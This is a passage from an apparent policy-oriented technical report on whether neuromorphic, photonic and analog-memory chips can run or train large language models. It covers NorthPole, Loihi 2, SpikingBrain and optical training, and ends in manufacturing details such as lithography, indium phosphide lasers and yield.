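The first technique gives each block of numbers a shared scale, set by the largest number in the block. The analog core then works on numbers in a fixed range, and a digital circuit restores the scale afterwards. The second technique amplifies each result before the converter reads it. Suppose a converter can read only whole numbers from −127 to 127. It reads both 3.2 and 3.4 as 3. If the chip first amplifies them eightfold, to 25.6 and 27.2, the converter reads 26 and 27, and dividing by eight gives 3.25 and 3.375. But any result above about 15.9 now exceeds the converter's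 range and comes out too low.

A photonic chip's accuracy depends on the width of its core. A wider core adds up more products, so its results cover a wider range, and a converter of fixed precision has to read them in coarser steps. Lightmatter's team told Dumé that the design could grow to 512 × 512. That would spread each conversion over four times as many MACs but, in the worst case, lose two bits of precision. A performance claim therefore can't combine a chip's energy use at one width with its accuracy at another.

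"16-bit" describes how the processor stores and scales numbers, but the analog output may be less precise. If 8-bit digital arithmetic is the fair comparison, the B200's lead in performance per watt grows to 5.5 times. Lightmatter sees its best prospects in models that run at 4 bits.

### Fast answers and many answers

Lightelligence, a photonic computing company that Dumé places in Singapore, published a *Nature* paper in 2025 on a processor called PACE. The paper's main result is about latency, the time one calculation takes from start to finish. A chip can have excellent latency but poor throughput, the number of calculations per second, or the reverse.

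PACE solves problems such as max-cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. It encodes a trial answer as 64 beams, each on or off, and sends them through a 64 × 64 grid of weights. Electronic circuits compare each result with a threshold to produce a new set of 64 ones and zeros, and the cycle repeats until the answer settles.

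Dumé reports that PACE solves an Ising problem, a closely related kind of problem, in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times as fast as the best GPU systems. That puts the GPU's time at about 2.5 microseconds, much of which may be the delay in starting a program. Each round on PACE takes a few nanoseconds, so 5 nanoseconds is enough for only one or two. The figure may therefore describe a single round, not a complete search for a good answer.

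One pass through the grid takes 8,192 operations. If PACE handles one trial answer at a time and each pass takes 5 nanoseconds, it performs about 1.6 trillion operations per second with one-bit inputs. A B200 performs 2,250 trillion per second with 16-bit numbers. PACE could be very useful where a machine has to react within nanoseconds, but its 500-fold advantage is no reason to expect faster training or cheaper text generation.

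PACE passes the first check. Lightelligence's *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026) quotes a reviewer who said that photonics researchers often draw optimistic conclusions about large systems from small demonstrations, and who praised the paper for measuring the entire PACE system. However, the company chose which review to quote. Lightelligence released PACE in 2021, so the system is older than the paper suggests.

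### How much of the speed-up reaches the user

Even a fair, measured speed-up applies only to the part of the work that the new chip does. If that part takes a fraction f of the original time and the chip does it s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole job is:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that a chip does not accelerate limits the speedup of the whole job. Suppose a chip does 80% of the work 100 times as fast. A job that took 100 seconds now takes 20 seconds for the unchanged part and 0.8 seconds for the accelerated part, or 20.8 seconds in total. The whole job runs about 4.8 times as fast.

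| Share of the work on the new chip | Part runs 10 times as fast | Part runs 100 times as fast | Part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the 80% row, moving more of the work onto the chip would help far more than making the chip another ten times faster, which would add almost nothing. The formula leaves out the time needed to send data between the old chip and the new one. If that took 10 seconds in the 100-second example, the speed-up would fall from 4.8 to 3.2.

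The same formula works for energy, with f as the share of the original energy. Lightmatter concedes that even if calculation used almost no energy, data transfer would still limit the whole system's efficiency. The company now concentrates on optical links.

An analyst can also use the formula in reverse. In the design by Bagchi and colleagues, attention ran almost twice as fast but a whole layer of the model ran only 1.18 times as fast, so attention must have taken about 31% of the layer's original time.

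The limit applies to any photonic processor that works beside a GPU. In November 2026, the German company Q.ANT presented one that can perform Fourier transforms (a way of splitting a signal into frequencies) with light. ServerNews' *Фотонные сопроцессоры Q.ANT NPU Gen 2+ ускорят работу ИИ* (2026) explains that the processor supplements conventional processors rather than replacing them. A customer would need to know how much of a model's running time goes to these transforms, which many language models don't use.

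### NeuroBench

In 2023 a group of universities and companies proposed NeuroBench, a common test meant to include some of these checks and make results comparable. Before that, makers of neuromorphic chips reported results in synaptic operations per second, joules per inference or spikes per neuron, often on tasks that suited their own design.

Kashif and colleagues describe three layers. The task layer is the problem to be solved, such as classifying images, recognising gestures from a camera that outputs only changed pixels, predicting a sequence or controlling a device. The model layer is the spiking or ordinary network that solves it. The platform layer is the hardware, including GPUs, conventional processors and neuromorphic chips. Developers report accuracy, latency, power and energy per sample. NeuroBench provides open reference code.

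A good result can come from the network as easily as from the chip, so it helps to test them separately. Running the same network on two chips isolates the effect of the hardware and its software, while running two networks on the same chip isolates the effect of the networks. Reporting accuracy alongside energy use also makes it harder to hide a loss of accuracy behind an energy saving.

NeuroBench's shared format makes omissions easier to see, but the people who run the test still have to measure the same parts of each machine, so Kashif and colleagues are too generous in calling it a systems-level audit. The benchmark also can't always produce a ranking. If one chip is 90% accurate and uses 1 millijoule per sample, and another is 93% accurate and uses 3, the better choice depends on the application. Results from different tasks aren't comparable, since a "sample" may be one small image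 or several seconds of video.

For compute governance, the choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. The tasks that Kashif and colleagues list are mostly small and suited to sensors, and none involves generating text with a large language model. A chip could therefore do very well on NeuroBench without enough memory to hold even a small language model. Kashif and colleagues also don't mention photonic processors in their list of platforms.

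## Whether the chip can run and train large models

A chip may be able to run large models but not train them, so the two abilities need separate tests. A chip that only runs models leaves developers dependent on conventional chips for training, so rules about large training runs still work. It could still weaken governance, since anyone who has a model's weights, whether downloaded or stolen, could run the model without GPUs. A chip that could also train large models would weaken governance much more, because developers would no longer depend on conventional chips for training.

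Kashif and colleagues blur the distinction between running and training a model when they use IBM's NorthPole as evidence that rules based on counting operations may overlook powerful systems. The model in their example has 3 billion weights and was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1.8 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of thumb. NorthPole can't train models, so other hardware performed all of those operations, and a regulator could count them as usual.

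### Room for the weights

The quickest check is whether the model fits in memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Two NVIDIA Rubin GPUs can hold that with 76 gigabytes to spare. A NorthPole card keeps everything in 192 megabytes of on-chip memory, so the weights alone would fill about 2,600 cards.

Real systems need more cards because they also have to store the intermediate results of each conversation. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) lists how many cards each of four models needs. IBM has run the two smaller models and has only planned the layout of the other two.

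| Weights in the model | Cards filled by the weights alone | Cards in IBM's layout | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 8 billion | 21 | 84 | 4.0 |
| 20 billion | 52 | 104 | 2.0 |
| 120 billion | 313 | 440 | 1.4 |

At these ratios, a trillion-weight model would need between 3,700 and 10,500 NorthPole cards. The 8-billion-weight system draws about 119 watts per card, including the servers, so one copy of the trillion-weight model would draw between 0.4 and 1.3 megawatts. Two Rubin GPUs draw about 5 kilowatts, based on NVIDIA's figures for a whole site. NorthPole would probably answer each user faster, but it would make a very large model easier to detect.

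Training a model takes far more memory than running it. In a common recipe, each weight needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction and size of the correction), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser uses to set the size of each step. A trillion weights need 16 terabytes, 32 times as much as the 4-bit model. That would fill 56 Rubin GPUs or about 83,000 NorthPole cards. The hardware must also store each layer's results until it has calculated the corrections, or spend time recalculating those results.

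### IBM's NorthPole tests

The 3-billion-weight model comes from Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*. They cut an 8-billion-weight design down to 14 layers to fit it into one server. Each of these layers has its own card, and the output layer uses two more. Each card passes only a small list of numbers to the next, so ordinary server connections are fast enough. With 28 conversations at once, the 16 cards produced 28,356 tokens per second on 672 watts.

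The team reports that NorthPole produces 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as an NVIDIA H100 serving one user.

| Hardware | Conversations at once | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 0.99 | 42 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1 | 2.46 | 0.58 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 4.8 |
| NVIDIA L4 | 64 | 46 | 19 |

With 16 users on the H100, NorthPole's advantage falls to about ninefold. Its advantage over the L4, a smaller GPU designed for running models, is only 2.2-fold, although the L4 takes 47 times as long per token. The GPUs also had to use 16-bit intermediate values, because the team knew of no GPU software for NorthPole's 4-bit ones. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute most of the gain to fast on-chip memory and some to the shorter numbers. This is plausible because the gain is largest where a GPU spends most of its time fetching weights. The gain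 is also impressive for a chip made on an older process than any of the GPUs.

The model lost little accuracy. On a Python programming test with ten attempts per problem, it solved 29.2% on NorthPole and 30.0% in its original form on a GPU. Both figures are low because the team cut training short to concentrate on the hardware.

A year later, DeBole and colleagues ran IBM's Granite 3.3, a complete model with 8 billion weights, on 84 cards. It served 28 users at 2.8 milliseconds per token. The model averaged 56.8 on 19 tests, against 56.4 for the original 16-bit model. To reach that score, the team had to fine-tune the shortened model for two weeks on eight H100s.

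The energy result was much less impressive. The 84 cards and their servers drew 10 kilowatts and produced about 9,550 tokens per second, or roughly one token per joule. The earlier figure of 42 was for a smaller model and left out the server, but idle cards probably explain much of the rest of the gap. The model passes through 81 stages, and each of the 28 conversations occupies one stage at a time, so about two thirds of the stages are idle. More users would fill them, but the system has no memory left for their conversations. When the team doubled the text length from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the number of users fell from 28 to 14. The system can therefore hold about 57,000 tokens of conversation, less than half of one 128,000-token text.

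### A language model on Loihi 2

Intel's Loihi 2 has run a much smaller model, with 370 million weights, which Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted for the chip in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. Most of the model's weights can take only three values (a positive number, its negative or zero), so the chip adds or subtracts inputs instead of multiplying them. Instead of attention, the model uses a fixed-size memory that it updates with every token. This suits Loihi 2, whose neurons keep their own state, and the energy per token doesn't rise as the text gets longer.

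The team put each of the model's 24 blocks on its own chip. The system generated 41.5 tokens per second, using 405 millijoules per token. A similar-sized model on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for devices such as robots, generated at most 15.4 tokens per second and used at least 785 millijoules per token.

Abreu and colleagues first estimated the energy use from a single chip, at 59 millijoules per token. The measured figure for 24 chips was seven times as high. Some of the extra comes from communication between the chips, and they expect further optimisation to bring the figure closer to the estimate. Until it does, the gap is a good reason to distrust projections from one chip to a large system. The 24 chips also don't include the layers that turn words into numbers and back, and the output layer would need seven more chips.

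The model's quality is the bigger problem. The version prepared for Loihi 2 averaged 39.8% on six multiple-choice tests, which the team ran on a GPU. Random guessing would score about 33%, and Qwen2, the 500-million-weight model in the Jetson comparison, averaged 51.1%. Loihi 2 therefore used half the energy to run a considerably worse model. The comparison with data-centre hardware also depends on the task. When reading a 16,000-token prompt, Loihi 2 uses 3.7 millijoules per token, while an H100 running the same model uses 0.9.

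Hala Point's 1,152 chips, at about 12 million weights each, would hold a model of roughly 14 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would take more than 70 such machines.

### SpikingBrain and its conventional chips

China's SpikingBrain models are much larger, but they were trained on GPUs. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of C550 GPUs from the Chinese firm MetaX to train one model with 7 billion weights and another with 76 billion, of which about 12 billion are active for any one token. The project is better evidence that China can train sizeable models without NVIDIA than that anyone can train them on neuromorphic chips.

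The team also started from a trained model. It took the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary open model, replaced its attention with kinds that need less computation, and continued training on about 150 billion tokens. For the 7-billion-weight model, that comes to about 6.3 × 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of what Llama 3 took. The team says conversion needs less than 2% of the computing of training from scratch, but that leaves out the computing already done on conventional chips to train Qwen.

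The "spikes" are whole numbers during training. Each neuron turns its value into a spike count in a single step, and a GPU handles that count as an ordinary integer. A neuromorphic chip could later expand the count into a series of spikes. About 69% of the positions in that series are empty, and the other 31% hold spikes. That share is far above the 5.7% at which Yan and colleagues' spiking network broke even on energy, although they assumed a different way of coding numbers as spikes. The best-known result, a more than hundredfold speed-up in producing the first token after a 4-million-token prompt, comes from the more efficient attention and would not need spikes.

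The successor, *SpikingBrain2.0*, took even less computing to make. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model and its image-reading version into 5-billion-weight models in under 7,000 NVIDIA A100 GPU-hours, or about nine days on 32 GPUs. They estimate from a simulation that a neuromorphic design would use about 47% less power than an 8-bit digital one. Part of the conversion used distillation, in which a new model learns to copy the outputs of a finished one. Producing those outputs only requires running the finished model, so even a chip that can't train models could contribute a little to training.

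### Language models in analog memory

A language model stored in analog memory arrays would never have to fetch its weights. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an A100 for models that fit on the chip. It is less certain whether the model's answers would still be good, and the evidence so far comes mostly from simulations.

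One remedy is to train the model to tolerate errors. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, did this for two small language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and found that despite the analog noise, they were roughly as accurate as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate values. But the extra training takes billions of tokens, and a developer would have to repeat it for every new model. Earlier analog studies of language models covered only models with 1 to 3 billion weights, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026).

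Karfakis and Gupta use a method that needs no retraining, on models with up to 14 billion weights. They simulated Microsoft's Phi-4 running on resistive memory with 6-bit converters, as the memory would be one day after programming. The model's average score fell from 74.4% to 27.0%, and their method brought it back up to 72.2%.

The method deals with a weakness of shared converters. All the columns in an array use the same converter range, so one very large output can make the readings of all the others coarser. The remedy is to multiply the weights beforehand by a rotation, R, which spreads large values over several columns, and to undo the rotation digitally afterwards:

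Wx = Rᵀ(RW)x

Suppose four outputs would have been 8, 0, 0 and 0. A suitable rotation turns them into four numbers of size 4, which fit into half the range. Rotation leaves the result unchanged on ideal hardware and makes it much more accurate on real arrays. It also shrinks large weights, so errors in the stored conductances matter less. If this works on physical chips, developers could move a model trained on GPUs to analog hardware with little extra work.

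Attention stays digital in this design because its data changes with every token. Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024), in *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, try to move it into analog memory as well. They use gain cells, which store a value as charge on a tiny capacitor, because they argue that resistive memory is too slow to write, uses too much energy and wears out too quickly. One array compares the new token with earlier ones, and a second combines the results, with no conversion to digital in between.

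In simulation, the design matched the accuracy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, after fine-tuning. For attention alone, the team reports up to 100 times less delay and up to 100,000 times less energy than a GPU. If attention takes 31% of a layer's time, as in the design by Bagchi and colleagues, making attention instantaneous would make the layer only 1.45 times as fast. Each layer of the model also attends to only the last 1,024 tokens. In the silicon version, charge leaks so quickly that a stored value falls to 37% of its original level after 5 milliseconds. At NorthPole's speed of one token per millisecond, the value would fade long before 1,024 tokens had passed. Cells made from newer oxide materials can hold a value for seconds.

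Researchers disagree about whether resistive memory could do this job. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) considers repeated rewriting feasible without using too much energy, and treats noise as the main difficulty. It finds that the first and most recent tokens of a text are the most vulnerable to noise, so a chip might protect only those.

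### Q.ANT's optical Fourier transform

Apart from BERT on Lightmatter's chip, photonic processors have run few language models. In November 2026, Q.ANT demonstrated a large language model running on its photonic processor alongside an AMD GPU. An optical Fourier transform replaced one demanding part of attention. *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, notes that the company gave no comparison of speed or energy use, so the demonstration shows that the combination works but not that it is better than a GPU alone.

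The Fourier transform is a clever choice of task because it multiplies its input by a matrix that never changes, so the processor avoids reloading weights, which is the usual obstacle to optical attention. But digital chips can use the fast Fourier transform, which takes roughly N log₂ N steps instead of the N² needed for a general multiplication by an N × N matrix. For N = 1,024, that is about 10,000 steps instead of a million, so doing the transform with light saves much less work.

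Q.ANT has also changed its account of what its chips are for. In June, Q.ANT (2026) presented an image generator and a forecasting model on its hardware as proof that light could handle the linear arithmetic at the core of AI. By late November the company was saying that GPUs handle linear arithmetic well and that its own chips are meant for complex nonlinear functions, according to *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026), also from iXBT. The same article reports a four- to fivefold energy saving in simulation from combining photonic and conventional processors, but Q.ANT's chief executive, Michael Förtsch, stressed that the company has not yet shown this on real hardware. Models designed for GPUs also need adapting to use the photonic chips efficiently, which more than 30 engineering teams are trying to do in a pilot at the cloud company IONOS.

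### Why training is harder

Precision is the first obstacle. Training changes each weight many times by tiny amounts. If a device can store 256 levels between −1 and 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.008 apart, and a change of 0.0001 disappears when the device rounds to the nearest level. The usual solution is to add up the small changes in separate digital memory until they are big enough to store on the device. That works, but it requires a precise number for each weight, which brings back some of the memory that the analog array was supposed to replace.

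Training also requires the chip to rewrite its weights constantly. IBM's two weeks of fine-tuning for the 8-billion-weight model took 128,000 steps, or about one every nine seconds. An analog chip doing the same job would have to reprogram its whole memory at every step, and resistive devices wear out and rarely store exactly the intended value. Energy is less of a concern, because the energy of each rewrite is spread over the roughly 131,000 tokens processed in that step.

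The hardest part of training is usually calculating the gradient. Backpropagation, the standard method, works backwards through the layers from the error in the model's output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. This requires an accurate mathematical description of every layer. A real analog or optical device never matches its description perfectly, and the mismatch can grow from layer to layer. If each of 40 layers made the signal 5% too large, the final signal would be about seven times its correct size. *Forward-Forward Training of an Optical Neural Network* (2023) says that backpropagation can't be used unless the optical system's function is fully known and can be differentiated.

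### Training with light

In the largest optical demonstration, *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) used direct feedback alignment. This method multiplies the output error by a fixed random matrix and sends the result to all the layers at once, instead of sending the error back through every layer. During training, the weights gradually adjust so that the random feedback becomes useful. Scattered light can do this multiplication, as in the white-paint example, and the team's device needs less than 30 watts for it.

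The team trained a language model with 1.07 billion weights. The optical device directly supplied the corrections for 330 million of them, and electronic hardware did the rest, including running the model forwards. Training took about 20 hours, compared with 2 hours for ordinary backpropagation. Keeping it to 20 hours required a very short context of 24 tokens, because the number of optical multiplications grows with the length of the text. The model learned to imitate the layout of film dialogue, but the lines it wrote had little logical connection to each other.

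Another network, which predicts temperatures from emissions, had 1.3 billion weights, 1.03 billion of which received the optical signal. It did much better than a version trained by backpropagation, but Wang and colleagues say this was partly because the settings suited the optical method. They expect the optical method to gain an advantage in very wide and deep networks. In the largest network they timed, with 96 layers, it took 13.09 milliseconds per example, compared with 13.39 for backpropagation, a difference of 2%.

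Forward-only methods also avoid the backward pass. In the forward-forward algorithm, each layer is trained separately on its own objective, so the developer can treat the physical device as a black box. The 2023 fibre experiment used this method with laser pulses in five metres of optical fibre. *Programmable Optical Spectrum Shapers as Computing Primitives for Accelerating Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) reports 88.54% accuracy for a small image network and describes the method as a practical way to train on the device itself. *Hardware-In-The-Loop Training of a 4f Optical Correlator with Logarithmic Complexity Reduction* (2025) reports that a related method achieves results comparable to backpropagation, but that the device needs further work before it can handle large datasets. All three experiments are far too small to show whether forward-only training would work for a large language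 model.

### Fine-tuning and the largest models so far

Fine-tuning may come to analog chips well before full training does. Li, Wu and Chen (2026) simulated fine-tuning Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*. They left the original weights unchanged in the analog arrays and trained only a small addition to each matrix, a standard technique called low-rank adaptation. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 addition has 131,000 weights, so the chip would rewrite less than 1% as many weights as it would if it trained all 16.8 million. They still had to correct for errors in the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates.

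A chip like this couldn't train a new large model, but its owner could use it to change how an existing one behaves without a data centre.

| Hardware | Largest language model run | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | 8 billion weights | None |
| Loihi 2 | 370 million, without the input and output layers | No language model |
| Analog memory | 14 billion, simulated | 8 billion, simulated fine-tuning only |
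| Photonic processors | BERT, and Q.ANT's hybrid with a GPU | 1.3 billion, with light supplying part of the error signal |
| MetaX GPUs (SpikingBrain) | 76 billion | 76 billion, converted from a smaller model |

The optical results are further from ordinary training than the number of weights suggests. The film-dialogue model was trained on 1.2 million tokens, each used twice, which takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations by the rule of thumb. Llama 3 took about 400 million times as many.

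## How the chip is made and who can make it

A chip that can run large models but not train them would still weaken compute governance if many factories could make it. Today's most advanced chips depend on TSMC of Taiwan and on lithography machines from ASML of the Netherlands. Several neuromorphic and photonic designs don't need those machines, but they still need electronics, memory and often lasers, which have their own supply chains.

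### The design kit

Every chip project starts with a process design kit, a set of files in which a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) describes the components it can make and the rules for laying them out. A digital neuromorphic chip can use the ordinary kit. An analog memory chip also needs a model of how much the memory cells vary and drift. A photonic kit has to describe how each waveguide, splitter and detector behaves at different wavelengths and temperatures. The foundry learns this only by making and measuring many of these components.

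The kit ties a design to one foundry, because other foundries' components have different sizes and properties. A developer that loses access to that foundry has to redo much of the design for another. This gives foundries, and the governments that regulate them, some influence even over chips made with old processes.

### Deep and extreme ultraviolet lithography

Lithography prints the design onto a silicon wafer. The foundry coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, projects part of the pattern onto it, washes away the exposed areas and etches the material underneath. It repeats this for dozens of layers. The narrowest line that a single exposure can print is roughly:

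line width = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ reflects the quality of the process. A good modern factory achieves a k₁ of about 0.3. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light. The best have water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and lets them print lines of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, and most have an NA of 0.33, which lets them print lines of about 12 nanometres.

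A foundry that has only DUV machines can still make finer lines by splitting a layer's pattern over several exposures, but each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way, and SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its 7-nanometre chips the same way. SMIC can't buy EUV machines because the Dutch government has not let ASML sell them to China.

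Intel's Loihi 2 is made on the most advanced process of any neuromorphic chip, a pre-production version of Intel 4. Intel says EUV sped up development by simplifying the layout rules. The chip has 2.3 billion transistors on 31 square millimetres, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Introduces 2nd Gen Neuromorphic Research Chip*. The first Loihi had 2.07 billion on 60 square millimetres, so Loihi 2 has about twice the transistor density. Intel advertises up to 15 times the "resource density", so most of that gain must come from the design.

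Node names are a poor guide to a chip's dimensions. Intel 4 used to be called Intel 7nm, and no important part of a "7-nanometre" transistor measures 7 nanometres. An analyst should ask which lithography machines and which type of transistor the process uses.

### Planar and non-planar transistors

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls the current through a channel. In a planar transistor the channel lies flat and the gate covers only the top. When the channel is very short, current leaks underneath, where the gate has little effect. Non-planar transistors raise the channel so that the gate can surround more of it. In a FinFET the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides, and in a gate-all-around transistor the gate surrounds the channel completely. Intel calls its gate-all-around version RibbonFET, and its *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced process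 and packaging technologies* (2025) lists a second generation for the 14A process.

The first Loihi already used 14-nanometre FinFETs, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). SpiNNaker2 uses planar transistors. Its designers chose GlobalFoundries' 22FDX process (*Low-Power Low-Latency Keyword Spotting and Adaptive Control with a SpiNNaker 2 Prototype*, 2020), which puts the transistors in a very thin silicon film on top of an insulator that blocks most of the leakage path. The chip can also adjust the voltage beneath the film while it runs, to trade speed against leakage. In *SpiNNaker 2* (2019), Mayr, Höppner and Furber planned to use this feature to save power.

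The SpiNNaker chip improved substantially while still using planar transistors. *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024) reports that the first version had 18 cores on a 130-nanometre process and that its successor has 152. The type of transistor also matters legally, because the US measure of performance density counts only the die area with non-planar transistors.

### Why waveguides can use older processes

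Telecoms light has a wavelength of about 1,550 nanometres in air and 450 in silicon, so a silicon waveguide is usually about 450 nanometres wide and 220 thick. A good DUV machine can print lines as narrow as a tenth of that width in one exposure. EUV would add almost nothing, because light would spread out and leak away in a much narrower waveguide.

Waveguides must be made accurately, even though their shapes are large. If a microring's waveguide is 1 nanometre too wide, the wavelength it responds to shifts by roughly 1 nanometre, and neighbouring channels on a common telecoms grid are only 0.8 nanometres apart. Photonic foundries therefore use fairly modern DUV machines, and heaters on the chip correct the remaining errors. An old factory with worn equipment may not be accurate enough.

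Nanometer figures in photonic chip announcements can be mistaken for process nodes. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University made a photonic chip called SPIN on a commercial "220 nm" platform, according to EIN Presswire's *High-Density Integrated Photonic Convolution* (2026), but 220 nm is the thickness of the silicon layer. The team tested SPIN, a small prototype with eight wavelength channels, on handwritten digits.

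### The electronics beside the light

Developers of photonic processors still want an advanced manufacturing process because it fits more transistors into the same area. Lightmatter's photonic processor has 50 billion transistors. At the transistor density of the first Loihi, they would cover about 1,450 square millimetres, far more than a lithography machine can print as one die. At the higher density of Loihi 2, they would cover about 670 square millimetres. These areas are rough because the mix of circuits differs from chip to chip.

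Converters can be made on an older process because they are partly analog, and analog circuits shrink less than digital ones, but they would then use more energy. By the estimates given earlier, an optical core 1,000 wide uses 20 femtojoules per MAC on conversions, while a GPU uses 70 in total, so the core would lose its advantage if an older process raised the energy of each conversion 3.5-fold. A wider core could restore the advantage but would need more light and lose some precision.

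The control logic and on-chip memory are ordinary digital circuits and gain the most from a newer process. The separate HBM is made in a different kind of factory. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. Stacking the memory dies is a large part of what makes HBM difficult to produce. If each of 16 dies joins the stack successfully 99% of the time, only about 85% of the stacks work.

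### Added materials

Resistive memory is the easiest to add to a standard chip. The foundry makes the transistors as usual and then puts the memory cells between the layers of metal wiring above them. It has to control a new material and keep the temperature low enough not to damage the finished circuits, but it doesn't need finer lithography.

Silicon photonic chips need germanium for their detectors because silicon is transparent at telecoms wavelengths. Foundries already know how to grow germanium on silicon. The detectors use very little of it, since even a one-micrometre film covering an entire 300-millimetre wafer would weigh less than half a gram.

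Thin-film lithium niobate requires more manufacturing changes. An electric field alters the speed of light in this crystal almost instantly, which makes it excellent for modulators. Silicon has no useful equivalent of this effect, so silicon chips use slow heaters or push electric charge through the waveguide, which absorbs some of the light. To use lithium niobate, a manufacturer bonds a film a few hundred nanometres thick to a wafer and etches waveguides into it. The crystal is hard to etch cleanly, and lithium can contaminate transistors, so most chip factories don't allow it.

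Q.ANT makes its lithium niobate processors on a converted older chip line at the research institute IMS CHIPS in Stuttgart. So an old line is enough for the optics, but the developer needs one it can dedicate to this material. It also needs special wafers, whose best-known supplier, NanoLN, is in Jinan, China.

### Lasers

Silicon can guide, split and modulate light but can't generate it efficiently. When an electron drops to a lower energy level, it usually gives up its energy as heat in silicon but as light in indium phosphide. Tom's Hardware puts the drop in pure indium phosphide at 1.34 electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 925 nanometres. Fibre links mostly use 1,310 or 1,550 nanometres, so manufacturers grow thin layers of related alloys on an indium phosphide wafer and adjust the alloys' composition to get the wavelength they want.

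The supply chain for indium phosphide lasers has little in common with ordinary chipmaking. Indium is a by-product of zinc processing, so producers can't easily increase output when demand rises. Crystal growers combine it with phosphorus to form large single crystals, which they slice into wafers called substrates. Other firms grow the alloy layers on the substrates and make the lasers. Sumitomo Electric of Japan and the US company AXT produce almost 80% of the substrates, and JX Advanced Metals produces about another 10%.

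The wafers are also small. AXT is still moving its customers from 3-inch to 4-inch wafers, and its 6-inch lines are only at the pilot stage, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*. Even a 6-inch wafer has a quarter of the area of a standard 300-millimetre silicon wafer.

The supply of indium phosphide wafers is a bigger problem than their price. A 6-inch wafer now sells for $5,000 on average, 250% more than before China restricted exports, according to Chen, Mo, Martina and colleagues (2026), in *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*. If each laser took up a square millimetre and only half of them worked, one wafer would still yield almost 9,000 lasers, at less than 60 cents of substrate each. An AI company would pay several times that, but a new substrate plant usually takes two to three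 years to start production.

### Fibres, testing and yield

Packaging a photonic chip takes work that conventional chips don't need. The core of a typical long-distance fibre is about 9 micrometres wide, some 20 times as wide as a silicon waveguide, so the chip needs a structure that widens the beam. A machine then has to position the fibre to within about a micrometre before the glue sets, often while measuring how much light gets through. Electrical connections don't need such precise placement because melted solder pulls the chip into position.

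The more fibres a switch has, the more likely it is to have a bad joint. Broadcom's 102.4-terabit switch would need 1,024 fibres for data, assuming 200 gigabits per second per fibre and separate fibres for each direction. If each joint had a 0.1% chance of failing, only 36% of switches would have no bad joints. A manufacturer can avoid most of this waste by testing each switch's 16 optical engines before mounting them. Each engine has 64 fibres, so 94% of engines would pass, and the manufacturer would discard the other 6% instead of whole switches.

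Testing also takes longer, except for digital neuromorphic chips, which go through the same electrical tests as any other processor. For an analog memory chip, the manufacturer has to program cells and read them back, and for a mixed-signal chip it has to calibrate individual circuits. It has to test a photonic chip with several wavelengths of light, and possibly at several temperatures.

In a conventional process, yield (the share of chips that work) depends on the chip's area. If defects fall at random at D per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A with no defects is e^(−AD). With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 97% of chips the size of Loihi 2 would have no defects, compared with only 45% of chips the size of IBM's NorthPole (about 800 square millimetres). In a photonic mesh, yield also depends on the number of components. If 99.99% of interferometers work, 66% of chips with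 a 64 × 64 mesh will have all 4,096 working. At the same failure rate, a chip with a million essential components would almost never work, so its designer needs far more reliable parts or a way to bypass the broken ones.

### Seven examples

A manufacturer can make the electronic and photonic chips on different processes, each suited to its part. TSMC's COUPE, for example, combines an electronic chip from the company's 7-nanometre family with a photonic chip made on a 65-nanometre process.

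| Device | Process and maker | Main remaining bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Intel 4, non-planar, EUV; Intel | Access to one of the few EUV factories |
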